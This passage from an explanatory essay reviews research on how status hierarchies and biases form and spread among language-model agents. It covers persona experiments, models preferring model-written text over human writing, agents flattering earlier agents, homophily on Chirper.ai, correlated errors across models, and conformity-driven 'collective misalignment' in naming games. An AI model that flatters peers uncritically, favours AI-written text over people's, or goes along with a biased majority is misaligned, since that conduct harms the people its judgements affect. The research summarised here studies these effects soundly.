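White personas were the least persuasive with all three models. They were also the least trusted in a second test, where the agents discussed graduate-level science questions. Men were the least trusted gender in only four of the six combinations of model and test, and were the most trusted when DeepSeek-V3 discussed science.

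These results contradict the simplest version of the loop, in which models copy human status rankings and defer to men and White people. Training models not to discriminate against disadvantaged groups may make them overcorrect when a prompt names a group explicitly. The loop could still operate, because any difference in expectations can give either group an early advantage.

Li and colleagues also report that male personas and White personas gave in more readily, mainly on the science questions. But in the persuasion test, White personas were the most stubborn racial group with Gemini, and women were the least stubborn gender with both GPT-4o and Gemini.

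Agents also tended to agree more with others who shared their persona. Persuasion attempts between Gemini agents succeeded 46.0% of the time when both had the same racial persona, compared with 33.7% across all pairings. Such favouritism would help whichever group is larger, since its members would meet more agents inclined to agree with them.

A model can have different expectations of two groups without treating them very differently in its answers. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) examined models' internal estimates of a user's expertise when the user mentioned their gender, race or economic background. The estimates varied more between groups than the reading level of the models' answers did. Stating the user's occupation generally narrowed the differences between groups in the answers. The paper found that the internal estimates also influenced the models' behaviour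 in other tasks. These estimates resemble the performance expectations in expectation states theory.

Language models that give polite answers can still show bias when they assign work. *Once Upon a Team* (2026) had language models assemble software teams and allocate tasks, and found that a candidate's pronouns and country affected which tasks they got, even after accounting for other differences between candidates. If the favoured candidates get the tasks that look best on a CV, the next model to read their records will have an apparently objective reason to favour them again.

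Barkett is more optimistic, taking the weak effect of credentials in the thesis's pilot as a sign that agents won't automatically defer to cues unrelated to the task or reproduce human biases about demographic groups. But none of Barkett's six conditions tested a demographic marker. The persona experiments also suggest that models can ignore one kind of cue and respond to another.

Even a weak effect can be a concern if something magnifies it. In a proportional urn model, an agent's chance of getting the next task equals its share of the record, so an agent that starts with 53% of the record can expect 53% of the work. If reinforcement is stronger than proportional, the same lead makes that agent more likely than its rival to end up with all the work.

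### The preference for model-written text

An agent's writing style can also serve as a marker. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024; published in *PNAS*, 2025), Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, academic paper or film. Five models served as both writers and judges, and each judge saw every pair in both orders.

The model judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones in 77% to 95% of trials, depending on the model, whereas human judges chose them only 36% of the time. Quality is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless the models noticed something useful that people missed. On average, the models chose model-written text in 78% of trials for products, but only 61% for abstracts and 63% for films.

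Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether models favour their own writing. Some models write text that every judge likes, and some judges like model-written text in general. After allowing for both, Żatuchin estimated that a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would very probably have detected a preference of five points, but could easily have missed one of two or three.

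The judges seem to favour a style common to model-written text rather than the output of a particular model. A job applicant can therefore avoid the problem more easily, by asking almost any model to rewrite a covering letter. People who write for themselves would be at a disadvantage, whereas Laurito and colleagues warn of discrimination against humans in general. The loop could then work through sales or job offers. For example, buyers' agents could choose products with model-written descriptions, those products would sell more, and the higher sales would make them look better.

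The order of the texts also affected the choices. In the runs where Żatuchin could measure this, judges picked the same position, first or second, both times for a median of 40% of items. An agent that sees each pair only once could therefore reject a seller because of its place in the list.

The judges were also choosing between texts without labels identifying the models that wrote them. A visible identity may influence their choices more. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that fabricated agreement among peers can steer a model's answers, and that the effect depends on who the peers are.

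### Does interaction make bias worse?

Combining several agents' judgements can strengthen a bias they share. Suppose two candidates are equally good, but each of five agents prefers the one with the favoured marker 60% of the time. If the agents judge independently and vote, the majority prefers that candidate 68% of the time. Voting strengthens a shared bias in the same way that it lets five fairly accurate agents outperform one. If the agents lean towards different candidates, their biases tend to cancel.

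Conversation can add a bias that the agents didn't start with. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) used three bias benchmarks to follow stereotypes as agents communicated. In the most extreme cases, communication produced new bias at a rate of 70%, spread bias to more than 80% of the agents and made stereotypes over three times as strong. Bias was generally worse in more densely connected groups and in competitive exchanges. A threefold increase could still be small or large in absolute terms, such as a rise in the rate of stereotyped answers from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

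*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) also found that bias grew among agents that showed little of it on their own. It attributes this to flattery, with later agents agreeing uncritically with earlier ones. Groups of unbiased agents can also develop a collective bias in naming games.

A few persistently biased agents can shift the opinions of the others. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) placed such agents among neutral ones that ran on Llama 3.2. The neutral agents moved towards the biased position faster and further than a standard mathematical model of opinion change predicted. They also came to justify their views in similar language, even where their opinions still differed. Anyone who checks for bias by reading the agents' reasons might therefore mistake repeated arguments for independent support.

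Interaction can also reduce bias if one agent's job is to remove the marker. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 system for answering questions about privacy in which one agent rewrote dialect into a standard form. This reduced the disparities between dialects. The answering agents could hardly discriminate by dialect if they never saw it, but rewriting could lose some of the speaker's meaning.

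To measure what interaction adds, researchers need to test the same agents alone and together on the same cases. They also need a group that votes without exchanging messages, because otherwise they could mistake the effect of voting for an effect of conversation.

### Homophily and exclusion on Chirper

Agents may also sort themselves into groups without a boss. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examines a year of activity on Chirper.ai, covering 32,000 agents and 7 million posts. Chirper.ai is a social platform similar to X where every user is a language-model agent. The agents could remember their past actions and choose whom to follow.

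The agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents whose posts were already similar to theirs, a tendency known as homophily. Connected agents became more alike over the following year, including those whose creators had given them no backstory. This is consistent with social influence, but a general drift towards the same style could explain part of it. The platform's posts became easier for a detector to recognise as AI-generated, so unconnected agents may also have been growing more alike.

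*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) found homophily by gender on the same platform. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to score the language of each agent's weekly posts from masculine to feminine. Individual scores changed over time, but agents consistently followed others with similar scores. The paper reports evidence that agents both chose similar accounts to follow and became more like the accounts they followed.

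Homophily can exclude a minority even if nobody ranks it lower. If 90 of 100 agents carry one marker, the other 10 carry another, and each agent follows only those that share its marker, a majority agent can have 89 followers and a minority agent at most 9. A system that treated follower counts as a sign of competence would then rank the minority lower.

Agents on Chirper were far less strict than this. Hashemi and Macy measured separation with a coefficient that is 0 when connections ignore a trait and 1 when agents connect only with those who share it. Between agents that had posted something toxic and those that hadn't, the coefficient was 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. For political leaning, it was 0.13, compared with 0.58 among people. By another measure, however, political polarisation was higher on Chirper, at 0.78, than among people, at between 0.33 and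 0.42.

Hashemi and Macy also tried a remedy they call Chain of Social Thought, which tells an agent to consider the harm a post might do before sharing it. They asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. The half that received the extra instruction were 43% less willing. The researchers measured what the agents said they would do, not what they later posted. The remedy also doesn't address homophily, since an agent could stop sharing toxic posts and still follow only agents like itself.

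## How fast status patterns form and spread

Barkett warns that AI systems could spread status patterns with "unprecedented speed." This combines two claims, one about how quickly ranks form within a small group and one about how quickly beliefs about rank spread through a society. AI's speed advantage over humans is much larger for spreading beliefs than for forming ranks.

### Ranks in small groups

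People also form ranks quickly. Fisek and Ofshe (1970), in *The Process of status evolution*, observed 59 groups of three people who had to think up an interesting topic for later groups to discuss. In about half of the groups, some members were already talking more than others in the first two minutes, though someone will often talk most by chance in such a short sample. The rest started out roughly equal and became unequal as they talked.

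AI agents could form status patterns in seconds rather than minutes, but this would make little difference to a team that works together for days. Agents also aren't always faster. On OpenAI's message board, the agent that came to direct much of the work arrived about ten hours after the founder's first message. A developer can rank agents instantly by giving them titles, but a manager can appoint a human team leader just as quickly.

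### How status beliefs spread among people

The sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway developed status construction theory to explain how beliefs about a whole category of people, such as the belief that men are more competent than women, spread from one small group to another.

*Global Diversity and Local Consensus in Status Beliefs* (Grow, Flache and Wittek, 2017) describes how status beliefs form and spread. A group working on a task develops a hierarchy, perhaps by accident. If the leaders happen to come from one category and the followers from another, members may conclude that the first category is more competent in general. They take this belief into their next group and treat people accordingly, which creates another hierarchy that seems to confirm it. *Creating and spreading status beliefs* (Ridgeway and Erickson, 2000) reports experiments in which people could "teach" a status belief to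 others just by acting on it.

A chance link between a category and apparent ability is more likely to recur if one category has more resources. Ridgeway (2014) explains in *Why Status Matters for Inequality* that resources make people look capable, and that both the advantaged and the disadvantaged then link this apparent ability to the category. People form such beliefs quickly. Once a belief is widely shared, it is hard to change, and it benefits members of the favoured category even when they are no richer than anyone else.

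A belief can spread quickly from person to person. If every believer convinced one new person a month, one believer could become a million in 20 months. But people mostly meet the same few others, which slows the spread. If the belief instead reached one new community of 100 people each month, it would take more than 800 years to reach a million.

Grow and colleagues simulated this obstacle by putting people into clusters and making them resist changing a belief that everyone around them seemed to share. Different regions could then keep different status beliefs. In an earlier model, where anyone could meet anyone and one experience was enough to change a person's mind, beliefs tended to spread through the whole population. Clustering alone didn't prevent this, because occasional contact between regions was enough to spread a belief among people who changed their minds easily.

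AI systems can avoid this obstacle because they don't have to learn a status pattern from one another. They can get it from identical weights, copied role prompts, messages or training data.

### Identical weights

Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. If the weights make the model trust "senior" agents too much, every copy has this tendency from the day of release. Keeping agents in closed groups, giving them short memories or resetting them won't remove this tendency.

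Weights carry general tendencies, not particular rankings. If agent A comes to dominate agent B during a task, copies of them elsewhere are unaffected. Similarly, Lee and colleagues note in their article on agent societies that commercial chatbots serve billions of users but don't influence one another over time. The same status pattern can therefore appear everywhere without spreading between agents.

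A correction can spread just as fast. If a company finds the fault, it can replace the model for all its customers, whereas nobody can correct a human prejudice in everyone who holds it at once. But the company can't replace copies that people have already downloaded.

### Why copies don't cancel one another's mistakes

Identical weights also produce correlated errors, which means that many agents make the same mistake at once. Suppose n agents each estimate how good a patch is, and their errors have variance s² and correlation r with one another. The variance of their average error is:

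s² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

The second term shrinks as the group grows, because errors peculiar to one agent tend to cancel. The first term doesn't shrink, because it comes from errors that the agents share. The table shows how much of a single agent's variance remains:

| Correlation | 3 agents | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 19% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 37% | 30% |
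| 0.77 | 85% | 79% | 77% |

With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand agents are only about as good as three independent ones.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one tempting answer on each question accounted for three-quarters of the mistakes, two unrelated models would still agree 59% of the time.

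But shared origins also make models' errors more similar. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, agreement on wrong answers averaged 42%. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and having the same basic architecture added about 8. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after controlling for these factors, so mixing models may become less useful as they improve.

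The correlation of 0.77 in the table comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and calls the three models a single oracle with noise. That description is too strong, because an event that surprises everyone pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. The human crowd on the forecasting site had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with about 0.175 for the models. If the crowd's error was mostly unforeseeable bad luck, that luck alone would give the models a correlation of nearly 0.5. A fair comparison would measure the correlation among individual people on the same questions.

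Correlated judgements can also shut people out. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job, but a marker that several models undervalued would disadvantage an applicant at every firm that used those models.

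### Copied role prompts

A prompt can define a complete hierarchy. If a popular software template names one agent "senior architect" and another "junior tester", every team that uses it starts with the same ranks. Barkett points out that developers could set up such roles in millions of instances at once, but gives no figures for how often developers reuse prompts.

Short memories and resets don't help here, because the software inserts the same prompt at the start of every session. Closed groups don't help either if they all use the same template. Mixing models could weaken the effect, since models respond differently to titles. In Barkett's experiment, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred about equally often whatever its label. The simplest remedy is to edit the template, which is much easier than finding and correcting a tendency in the weights. But teams that have made their own copies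 would have to edit those too.

### Messages between agents

Agents can pass on particular ranks and reputations in messages, for example by warning that agent B's patches are unreliable. They can also use messages to bring newcomers into an existing order, much as the experienced agents in Chicken Coop did through their moves. How fast status patterns spread this way depends on who can contact whom, so closed groups are a more effective barrier to this kind of spread.

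The best measurements of this kind of spread come from experiments on conventions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Two agents at a time each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five games but weren't told they belonged to a group.

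With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter by about round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 needed a similar number of rounds. If a round contains as many games as there are agents, as in a later study by the same team, 15 rounds is about 30 games per agent. Computers can play these games quickly, but the researchers measured time in rounds, not minutes.

Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference in their first game. The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents started with M 50.8% of the time. Agents that played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time. Those that failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

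Each agent had a bias that appeared only once it had a history, so testing a single agent with many invented histories could reveal what a group will do. The researchers, however, describe the result as collective bias without individual bias.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how four models chose between two words in each of the 1,365 possible memory states, then used these records to simulate groups of any size. The word pairs were socially sensitive, such as "White" and "African". GPT-4o had no initial preference between these two, but groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000.

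Larger groups reached more predictable results without taking much longer to agree. In medium-sized groups, the typical time to agreement grew only logarithmically with group size, so each tenfold increase in agents added roughly the same number of rounds. In the largest groups, the time to agreement levelled off.

This weakens the protection that closed groups offer. Human communities that rarely meet can develop different status beliefs, but large groups of the same model will tend to reach the same convention even if they never communicate. Different models sometimes settled on different words, as when groups of Qwen and Phi chose "her" over "his" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama chose "his". A mixed group might therefore take longer to agree, but Flint and colleagues didn't test one.

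### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used a rival one. In a comparable experiment with people, a committed minority of 25% was enough to overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the group's original letter. The 2% figure was about one agent in a group of 48, and agents in that test remembered only three games. One Llama 3.1 convention was so weak that the group abandoned it without any committed agents.

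These experiments studied how agents settle on conventions rather than how they form hierarchies. Everyone in the naming game gains by agreeing, whereas the agents at the bottom of a hierarchy may have reason to resist it. An agent that chooses the word "African" also doesn't necessarily treat Africans as more competent. The results suggest how quickly agents could come to share an arbitrary belief about who deserves deference, but not whether they would act on it.

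### A thousand agents agreeing

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) ran a larger experiment without memory or reward. They split agents evenly between two arbitrary options, then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it the other agents' current choices and asked it to choose again. The prompt contained no instruction to agree. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

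For nine of the ten models in the preprint, the probability of choosing the first option approximately followed this rule:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × m))

Here m is the first option's share of the group minus the second's. The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of the group supports the first option, so m = 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses that option 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. With β = 3.75, a value that fits GPT-4 Turbo well, it does so 82% of the time and the majority grows quickly.

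Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force in a larger group. Even when everyone agrees, each agent still has a chance of about e^(−2β) of switching when asked again. In a group of N agents, we would then expect about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. This is less than one only if:

β > ½ × ln N

The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. With most models, the majority force also fell as groups grew, which limited group size. The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

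The evidence at 1,000 agents is thin. In the preprint, GPT-4 Turbo's time to agreement at that size comes from one run, and the researchers inferred from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force that it could coordinate 1,000 agents. They compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain relationships with about 150 to 300 others. But the agents had no relationships to maintain. As Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, they only saw simple choices, and a person could also read a list of 1,000 votes and join the majority.

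This experiment doesn't concern rank either, since every agent's choice counted equally. A follow-up more relevant to rank, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), reports that models accepted a group's wrong answers to simple visual questions more often when the prompt called its members "scientists" or "judges" than when it called them "kids" or "chatbots". A status cue could therefore help a mistake spread.

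### Does forgetting help?

Short memory does little to prevent lasting shifts in a group's opinion if agents can see what others currently think. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), agents without any memory chose between opposing opinions on social and political issues. The researchers added 35 agents that always backed one side to a group of 50, then removed them. On a question about gender, the group changed sides and stayed there. After the removal, the remaining agents could still see the new majority opinion.

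The effect didn't always last. On a question about renewable energy, the researchers added 225 such agents, but the group returned to its original opinion after those agents left. The paper warns that small numbers of agents can tip a population, but 35 added agents in a group of 50 is not a small number.

To break such a pattern, an operator would have to reset the whole group's opinions or hide them from the agents for a while. If agents are reset one at a time, each will see the same majority and probably rejoin it. A reset agent could also pick up an old reputation again by reading it on a shared message board.

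### Agent output as training data

If developers train new models on text written by agents, status patterns can pass from one generation to the next. This is the slowest of the four routes because it takes at least one new round of training. It also passes on general habits, such as praising senior agents, more reliably than the ranks of particular agents, which may appear in only a few transcripts.

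Fresh human text can limit how much a habit grows as models train on earlier models' output. Suppose human text favours people with impressive titles by 10 percentage points, and each new model exaggerates the preference in its training text by a fifth. If half of the training text always comes from people and half from the previous model, the preference levels off at 12.5 points in the text and 15 in the model. If all of it comes from the previous model, the preference grows by a fifth with each generation until it can't grow any further. Removing transcripts in which agents defer for no good reason would also limit the effect. Resetting the agents wouldn't help if developers had already saved their transcripts for training.

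Models could also influence their successors through people who adopt the models' opinions and write them down. Spiro tested whether people adopt models' opinions, using 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but the shift was no longer statistically significant after controlling for movement towards the correct answer. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and these forecasters were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

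### Flash crashes and filter bubbles

Barkett supports the speed claim with two comparisons. One is to flash crashes, in which prices collapse and recover within minutes. Barkett writes that trading algorithms "synchronize to trigger flash crashes", citing work by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues on the US crash of May 2010. But Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had made that crash worse, not triggered it.

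The crash shows how quickly automated systems can react to one another through a shared signal, the price. It is a poor model of a lasting hierarchy, because prices largely recovered within the hour. Lee and colleagues also argue that trading algorithms mostly carry out strategies that firms have chosen, so the resulting patterns are attributable to the firms. Hierarchies that spread through copied prompts similarly depend on developers' choices.

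Filter bubbles form when personalised feeds mainly show people what they already agree with. They are an odd example of rapid spread because they would keep a belief inside one community, much like the clusters in Grow and colleagues' simulation. Filter bubbles may also have weaker effects than Barkett implies. During the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content in thousands of Facebook users' feeds by about a third and found no measurable change in political polarisation.
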